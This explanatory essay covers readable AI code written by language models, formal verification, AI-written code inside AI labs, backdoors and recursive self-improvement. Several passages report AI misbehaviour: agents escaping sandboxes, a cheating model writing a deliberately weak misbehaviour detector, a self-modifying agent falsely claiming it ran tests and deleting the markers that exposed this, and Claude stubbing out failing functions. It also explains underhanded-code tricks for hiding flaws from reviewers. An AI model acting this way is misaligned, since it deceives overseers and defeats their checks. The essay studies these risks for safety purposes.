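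*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that delegate work to one another. Each agent could pass its own safety test while the network had abilities that nobody had tested. The agents on OpenAI's message board also shared work, but most had the same skills, so they are better evidence for the power of pooled effort than for general intelligence arising from different specialists. The paper proposes that agents should deal with one another in controlled markets that keep records, track reputations and limit what passes in and out. Those limits would themselves be software, and they would have to hold against agents at least as good at finding flaws as the ones that escaped OpenAI's sandboxes.

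## Readable AI written by language models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on a learned model for every decision. A learned model can instead write a program and leave the decisions to that program. The result would be a plain-code AI, an AI system whose decisions come from readable source code, whoever or whatever wrote it. Language models might get further than hand coding did, because they write code much faster than people and have absorbed a lot of the knowledge that Cyc's staff struggled to write down.

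### Constructability

In 2024 two AI safety researchers, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, proposed building AI this way and called the method "constructability", or AI safety via pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which other programmers review before anyone merges it. When the program makes a mistake, a language model edits its source code, where gradient descent would adjust weights. For a program that plays Go, the process would go roughly like this:

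1. The program plays a game, and KataGo, a strong learned Go player, flags the move that lost it.
2. A language model explains in words what the better move was and why.
3. Another language model turns the explanation into a change to the code.
4. Automatic tests, simulations and reviewers, both AI and human, check that the change works and makes sense. Only then does it become part of the program.
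5. The cycle repeats until the program plays well. People audit all the code before release, remove any dangerous skills, and do not let the program learn afterwards.

The language models would stay in the laboratory under close monitoring, and only the audited program would be released. Gédéon and Segerie said this would need an international agreement to keep powerful learned systems in laboratories, and that such an agreement looked very unstable. They also assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the model writing the code would not be hiding a long-term plan of its own.

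They thought a fully autonomous general AI would be too dangerous even if people could read its code, because a powerful autonomous agent might still replace humanity. They preferred many narrow programs working together, as in Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services. A household robot might have one program for washing dishes and another for walking the dog.

Their case for feasibility included a rough estimate of the code's size. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, which they gave as the size of Apple's macOS. The ten-line figure is the weak part of this estimate, since some concepts, such as a friend's face, may be impossible to express in so little code.

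### The flower recogniser

Gédéon and Segerie tested the idea on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They started with a diagram of the parts that make up objects, such as the window, body and wheels of a car, and found that the language model Claude could extend such a diagram sensibly as it saw more images. They then built a detector for one kind of flower by combining two very small networks, one trained to recognise the petals and the other the disk in the middle. The combined detector recognised whole flower heads and was right 85% of the time.

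The complete system classified 76% of images correctly (the figure first published was 79%). Half the images showed the flower, so guessing would get 50% right, and the system had therefore learned something. An ordinary neural network with about 1,000 parameters, trained on the whole task at once, classified 92% correctly, making a third as many mistakes.

It was also less readable than the proposal suggests. The petal and disk detectors were tiny trained networks, and the researchers cut the photographs into parts with Segment Anything, a far larger learned model. Only the diagram showing how the pieces fit together was readable. This was a quick first attempt with the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence of what better models could do.

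### Control programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote

Much stronger evidence comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* They gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of a simulated environment and asked for a program that would act well in it. The agent could test and revise its programs. The finished program ran without any language model and received only the observations that a trained network would get.

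Astra's programs beat a standard reinforcement-learning method on 15 of 16 games and control tasks. In one battle from the video game StarCraft, three Stalkers (which shoot) and five Zealots (which fight at close range) face three Stalkers and six Zealots. The programs won every test of this battle, and the trained networks won about 6%. The programs did worse only in a battle of eight marines against nine, where they won 85% and the networks won 95%.

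The programs also needed less practice. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, Astra reached the target after 1,789 steps of experience, while DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns its own model of the environment, needed 400,000. The difference was small for a two-legged walking robot, at about 530,000 steps against 633,000 for the network that learned fastest. DreamerV3 also eventually walked better. These counts exclude the enormous amount of data and computing used to train Astra.

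Zhang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agent had only recordings of earlier attempts and could not practise. In the table, random behaviour scores roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. The last row instead gives the percentage of instructions carried out.

| Tasks | Astra's programs | Best average from trained networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steering through mazes | 177 | 62 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 72 | 63 |
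| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90 | 54 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 60 | 81 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17 | 35 |
| Following written instructions | 99% | 65% |

The programs did worst on tasks that required precise continuous movement and best on those where a few explicit rules were enough. On the instruction-following tasks, Astra's programs succeeded every time, even when Astra had no recordings.

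Many of the rules are easy to read. In the StarCraft program, a Stalker retreats if the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 if the Stalker has just fired. When the walking robot kept falling over, Astra lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. But for a simulated running cheetah, Astra fitted a statistical regression to ten recorded runs, so that program is itself a learned model.

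The main qualification is that Astra could read the source code of the worlds it was writing for, which specifies exactly how objects move, what earns a reward and when the episode ends. No such code exists for a real kitchen or city. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some experiments without this access, the programs still did well in most of the games, winning 91.5% of StarCraft battles on average instead of 96.2%. But on a kitchen task with few successful recordings, the share of attempts that completed all four jobs fell from 92% to 3%. The games are also public and widely used, so Astra's training data probably included descriptions of them, and perhaps their code. It might do worse in a world that was new to it.

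The programs were also brittle. When the researchers cut the distance that units could see from nine to five, the program that had won every battle of Stalkers and Zealots won 6% of them. Astra then revised the program once without testing it, which raised its win rate to 34%. A similar revision of the marine program for a battle of 27 against 30 never won.

### Whether rules can cope with a messy world

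Sceptics of plain-code AI doubt that anyone could write a function to count the palm trees in a 4K photograph, which is a list of almost 25 million numbers. They argue that because the categories are fuzzy and the outputs have to be probabilities, any function that works will be an enormous table of numbers with some complications on top, no easier to read than a neural network. They think a large team of superhuman programmers could perhaps write a chatbot by encoding vast amounts of knowledge, but that it would be helpless against someone who deliberately put it in situations the programmers had not foreseen.

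People on the other side point out that neural networks need many examples, and that in many important situations few are available. Someone who wants to predict the positions of the planets could train a network on 10,000 observations, but programming Newton's laws would work much better. A robot in somebody's house, or an assistant learning a new job, has to learn from a handful of cases. If an AI could propose explicit rules and check them against those cases, it might do better than a network that has to learn everything from data.

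Gédéon and Segerie think the main uncertainty is how far AI can go without networks of densely connected units. They think Sutton's bitter lesson leaves this open, because they read it as a claim that computing power and search are necessary, not that deep learning is. A coding model that tries thousands of edits uses both computing power and search. An edit like the retreat rule for Stalkers also builds in the kind of specific knowledge Sutton warned against, but his warning may matter less when a machine adds that knowledge.

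The experiments with Astra support the second side on the question of scarce data. They don't tell us much about the palm trees, because the StarCraft program received distances and health points as ready-made numbers and never had to find a Zealot in an image. The difficulty with robot hands fits the sceptics' view better.

As a compromise, a learned model could handle perception while readable code makes the decisions. People could then check the decisions, but only if they assume that the learned model describes the world correctly. The code would also need a model of how the world responds to its actions, and language models have started to write those too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, concludes that executable code is the better form for these models where a domain follows precise rules. The survey lists code-based models of physical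 games, websites and logic puzzles, but none of human behaviour. The cauldron robot would need a model of human behaviour to predict whether Mickey is about to reach for the switch.

### What a proof about a program guarantees

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes a similar plan with a stricter test. People would stop deploying their most powerful neural networks and use them to discover algorithms instead. The networks would then write out these algorithms as ordinary code, which would have to be formally verified. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in English and hope that the code is right. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a toy case in which his group automatically extracted an addition algorithm from a network, rewrote it in Python and proved it correct for all numbers.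 He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned, much as people can write down more of their knowledge than cats can.

One of the tasks in Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, is to add two binary numbers. The specification, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
add(a, b) returns result
    requires: every item in a and b is 0 or 1
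    ensures:  every item in result is 0 or 1
    ensures:  value(result) = value(a) + value(b)

value(empty list)        = 0
value(x, then the rest)  = x + 2 × value(rest)
```

The lists start with the ones digit, so [1, 1, 0] is 3, [1, 0, 1] is 5, and a correct program can return [0, 0, 0, 1], which is 8, for their sum. The specification does not include a method for adding. The AI has to write the program and a proof that the last two conditions hold whenever the first one does. A person doesn't need to understand the proof, because a separate checker can verify every step, and Tegmark says such a checker takes only about 300 lines of Python.

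The proof covers every possible pair of inputs. Numbers of 64 binary digits form 2^128 pairs, which is too many to test. But the proof guarantees only the properties in the specification. A program that counted upwards from zero until it reached the sum would pass, even though it could take more than a thousand years to add two large numbers at a billion steps a second. *P³* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem, in which AI agents sometimes satisfy a specification with programs too slow to be useful. The proof also assumes that the checker, the compiler and the computer work properly.

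Bursuc and colleagues tested nine language models on thousands of such tasks in three languages. Dafny and Verus (a tool for the language Rust) fill in many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually requires more of the proof to be written out.

| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved | Best single model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust (Verus) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

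The results have improved quickly since then. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under roughly the original conditions, with no reasoning before the answer, hardly more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks in 2025. When it could reason, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with fifty. Yao left out several groups of tasks with less reliable specifications, so the 95% is not directly comparable with the 27% in the table. Most of the tasks also need fewer than 100 lines of code, and a useful robot would need far more.

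As proofs get easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result is at least zero. A program that always returns 0 then passes, even for the list [5, 3, 7]. This example comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which also measured how often specifications are too weak. The researchers rebuilt another team's system for writing verified code, and the checker accepted 99.1% of its programs on one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition about their result, so the proofs covered things like whether the program stops, not whether its answer was right. In the researchers' own system, which required such a condition, 11 to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of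 successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had bad translations from another language.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the physical world

Specifying addition is easy compared with specifying that a robot will not hurt anyone. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro, proposed a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI that tries to do this. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate. Because the world is uncertain, the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

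That limit depends heavily on the world model. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then about 1%, ten thousand times higher.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this difficulty is fundamental. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, he says, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about an AI acting in the real world. He adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades.

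Omohundro answered him in the discussion of the post. He wrote that known physical laws cover practically everything that happens on Earth, and that each branch of engineering has formal models with design rules for safe systems. He added that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design new ones to be verifiable. Other participants doubted that knowing the fundamental laws helps much. They argued that physicists could not work out from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure, and would need experiments to find out which approximations to use.

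Another participant's objection seems stronger to me, and it doesn't depend on physics. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it never sends a harmless-looking request that triggers an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world. The specification would have to describe every way in which everything else could go wrong. This problem is even greater for a proof that a piece of artificial DNA is harmless. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that criticises such plans, says one biological proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

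When pressed, Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, not to prove that a brain-like AI would always behave safely. The first goal is much more achievable. For the server that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, for example, a programmer can write down and prove the condition that no user can read what another user has stored. Dickson's objection is convincing against a proof that an AI will do no harm, but it doesn't weaken most of the case for verified servers, locks and encryption. A dangerous AI could still act through people or unverified machines.

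### How readable code can hide its purpose

Reviewers of AI-written code also have to consider that the AI might be trying to deceive them. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, showed that people can do this well. Contestants wrote short C programs that looked clear and innocent but secretly did something wrong. The best entries had flaws that would pass for honest mistakes if anyone found them.

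Entrants in a 2008 programming contest had to black out part of an image while letting someone recover the hidden part. John Meacham won with a program for a format that stores the brightness of each pixel as a written number from 0 (black) to 255. His program replaced every digit in the hidden part with a zero, so 255 became 000 and 7 became 0. Both display as black, but the number of zeros still shows whether the pixel was bright or dark, which is enough to read black text on a white page. A reviewer would see a loop that overwrites digits with zeros, which is what a program for blacking out images should do.

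The 2015 contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked for software to check whether a warhead was genuine by comparing its radiation with a reference. Linus Åkesson's winning entry used the same name in different files for two kinds of number, one taking up twice as much memory as the other. Each file looked correct by itself, but the program misread the data and could accept a fake warhead.

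Strict coding rules make this kind of trick harder. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory bans functions that call themselves and requires every loop to have a limit that another program can check. But Meacham's trick can be done without breaking these rules. A formal proof that every pixel in the hidden area is black would not catch it either, because the pixels really are black. To rule it out, the specification would have to require that the output file not depend on the hidden pixels in any way, and someone would have to think of that requirement in advance.

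Anthropic's cheating model has already tried something similar, by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the flaws that a hostile model plants. If it plants ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives, but the reviewers will almost certainly catch at least one. They can stop using the model and recheck everything it wrote if that flaw is obviously deliberate, but if it looks like an ordinary bug, they will fix it and carry on. Reviewers of plain-code AI therefore need to treat suspicious bugs as evidence about the model that wrote them, which is difficult because honest models also make mistakes.

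### Safer AI, or a new route to a dangerous one

For narrow tasks, replacing a learned model with a program written by that model would probably make AI safer. In a readable program, the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right would be a line of code that a reviewer could question. A program that does not learn also cannot develop new tendencies after the review. Readable code can still have the wrong objective, as the cauldron robot does, but people would have a better chance of finding the mistake before release.

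The benefit is smaller if nobody deploys the readable version. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it can't compete as a replacement for generally capable AI, and the results so far support that. Astra wrote good programs for small simulated worlds, but it can do far more than any of those programs, so companies that want its full abilities will keep using the model.

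The same work could also remove an obstacle that has so far kept plain-code AI harmless, which is the labour of writing it. A thousand copies of a language model, each writing one rule a second, would match Cyc's 30 million rules in a little over eight hours, though the rules might be no more useful than Cyc's. It would still be unclear whether a readable program can predict the physical world and people well enough to plan against them. Nothing Astra wrote comes close, and the sceptics think no readable program ever will.

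If they are wrong, the program could be dangerous in ways that the model that wrote it was not. Gédéon and Segerie worried that someone might leak the code, and that plain code might sometimes run extremely fast or learn from very little data. A small program would not need the large servers that a worm guided by a language model would, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover it. Defenders who captured a copy could at least read it and work out what it would do next, which they could not do with a neural network.

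For now, producing a dangerous plain-code AI would require a learned model that was already very capable, and that model would usually be the greater danger. The exception would be if the model's owners guarded it well but freely released the programs it wrote, because they assumed that people can control any code they can read.

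## AI-written code inside the laboratories that build AI

Language models now write most of the new code at some of the companies that train them. This code includes the programs that train new models and test them. People can still read the code, but they read a shrinking share of it.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared program) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it. Both companies measured their own code, and they may attribute lines differently.

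Definitions can change these figures a lot. In autumn 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Anthropic now says that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are probably not writing more code by hand than they did then. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that the company failed to trace, so Claude's true share is probably higher than 80%. Anthropic also accepts that the eightfold increase almost certainly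 overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the work took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

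Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds. He merged the result after it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each operating system.

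The change added over a million lines, so a person reading nonstop for 11 days would have to read about 3,800 lines an hour to finish. Copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he mainly checked that those copies were catching discrepancies and following the guide.

The label "human-written" is just as hard to apply. People made most of the decisions in Bun's design, and Claude copied that design closely enough that Sumner's team finds the new code familiar. The port is much easier to trust than a program that Claude designed from scratch, because the old version provided a model to follow and an independent set of tests.

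Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Some came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, a debugging check also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the check, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished product, so the file never reached the list. Someone comparing the two versions could easily have missed it. But Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

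### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that is not an AI laboratory. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the number per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been before. Other things at the company also changed, so the paper's more cautious estimate of the effect of AI itself is 1.46 times.

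The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, though the number of reviews with comments still rose.

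The share of changes that developers later reversed, one measure of code quality, stayed about the same. But as He and colleagues point out, this measure misses hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that open-source projects sped up only temporarily after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor. Automated warnings about their code rose by about 30% and its complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted.

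In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks, and 45% of the solutions contained a known type of security flaw. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws and chose tasks where they could occur, so the rate in ordinary code is probably lower. The test also predates 2026's models. Anthropic says many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as people's, though they judged it worse in late 2025.

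Public code from AI developers shows a smaller change in reviewing habits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with them. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

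Other open-source projects have less review on record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of the pull requests AI agents wrote for popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. None of these studies covers the private code that trains the most capable models. The only evidence about review of that code is Anthropic's own statement that human review has become a bottleneck.

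Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change. When the company tested this on older code, it found that Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, though the existing checks had missed all of them.

Adding copies of the same AI reviewer may not catch many more bugs. Suppose one copy misses 20% of bugs. If two copies made independent mistakes, together they would miss 4%. But if half of the missed bugs are ones that no copy can recognise, two copies would miss about 11%, and any number of copies would still miss at least 10%. An AI reviewer from another company or a human reviewer would probably miss different bugs.

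### A back door that appears in no source file

Reviewing every line would still not guarantee that a program is safe. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often use an old version of a compiler to translate the source code of the new one. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

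1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and inserts a secret password whenever it translates that program.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler itself, and inserts both additions whenever it translates a new version.
3. Translate and install this altered compiler, then delete both additions from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler will put the back door into every later version of both. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create themselves. A simpler attack of this kind happened in 2015, when developers downloaded altered copies of Apple's Xcode tools, which secretly added malicious code to their iPhone apps.

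David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the final program should be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit. A hidden addition would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same addition. The test shows only that the machine code matches the source code, so somebody still has to check the source code.

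### When a model writes the tools that build its successor

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the translated version of Bun since June 2026. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in his copy of Claude Code. Claude therefore wrote part of the tool that people use to write more software with Claude, including the code that builds later models. There is no evidence that Claude hid anything in it. If it had, Wheeler's test could help find a hidden addition in the machine code, but not a deliberate weakness in source code that nobody read closely.

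The training of a neural network is harder to check. The training code and data correspond to the source code, and the finished weights correspond to the machine code. A model that helps write the data could pass on a trait that no one would find by reading the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by giving a model a preference for owls and having it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned animals. A tendency to misbehave spread in the same way.

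The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different origins. This suggests that developers could adapt Wheeler's second-compiler test by having an unrelated model write the data and comparing the results. The comparison would be much weaker than Wheeler's, in which two correct compilers lead to identical programs, because two training runs on different data produce different weights even if nothing is wrong. Developers could compare only how the models behave, and bad behaviour has already survived standard tests in a model trained to cheat.

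Laboratories can also monitor their agents as they work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated checks and sent about 50 of them to human reviewers. The reviewers can investigate the worst cases only if the automatic systems pick them out.

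### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Code written by a model can improve later learned systems by making their training more efficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes another program that scores the results.
2. Google's Gemini models read earlier versions and their scores, and propose changes.
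3. The scoring program runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the promising ones as material for further changes.

AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict what it would do. AlphaEvolve also made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. That calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that.

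The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also published in May 2025, improves the scaffold around a model instead. It starts with one programming agent, which reads records of its failures and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps working versions in an archive and picks the next one to modify from there. It doesn't always pick the best, because a mediocre version can lead to a good one later. The system relies on tests to judge changes, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

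After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a procedure for comparing several solutions. But the language model's weights never changed, which limited how far the agent could improve.

The agent also sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not, and the researchers asked it to fix this. They detected false claims through markers in its records, and one version cheated its way to a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers. As with EURISKO's self-crediting rule, the researchers could find the cause because the change was in readable code.

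### Whether the improvement feeds itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the index covers about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and that one Claude model studied how staff did them while another rated how automated they were. The rise is probably real, but a model's ratings of its own contribution need an outside check.

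Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if the tasks that Claude leads had once taken 26% of working time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

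- how much training methods improve for each increase in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much effective research effort rises with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score
- how many points a model gains from better training methods, which they put at about 6.5 for each unit of improvement on a logarithmic scale.

The middle number must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Claude would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

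The 9% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low as an average. It comes from a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent return would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

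Anthropic's own tests offer some evidence that Claude's advantage over people is much larger at reaching a goal somebody has set than at choosing one. Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. A judging model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

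The main argument against acceleration is that something other than code will limit progress. New methods need experiments, which require computing power that AI-written code cannot supply. Some improvements also work only at a large scale, so they help little until a company has enough chips. Progress can also stall when AI improves one part of training but not another, as the small saving from AlphaEvolve's faster calculation illustrates. Cunningham and colleagues think that even if acceleration sustains itself, in the near term it is more likely to do so in narrow skills that are easy to test, such as software development and mathematics, than in AI's broader abilities.

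Outsiders cannot settle this with the data they have. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. The evaluators could measure how much each new model speeds up research by giving it to some teams before others, and check how much of the new code anyone has read.
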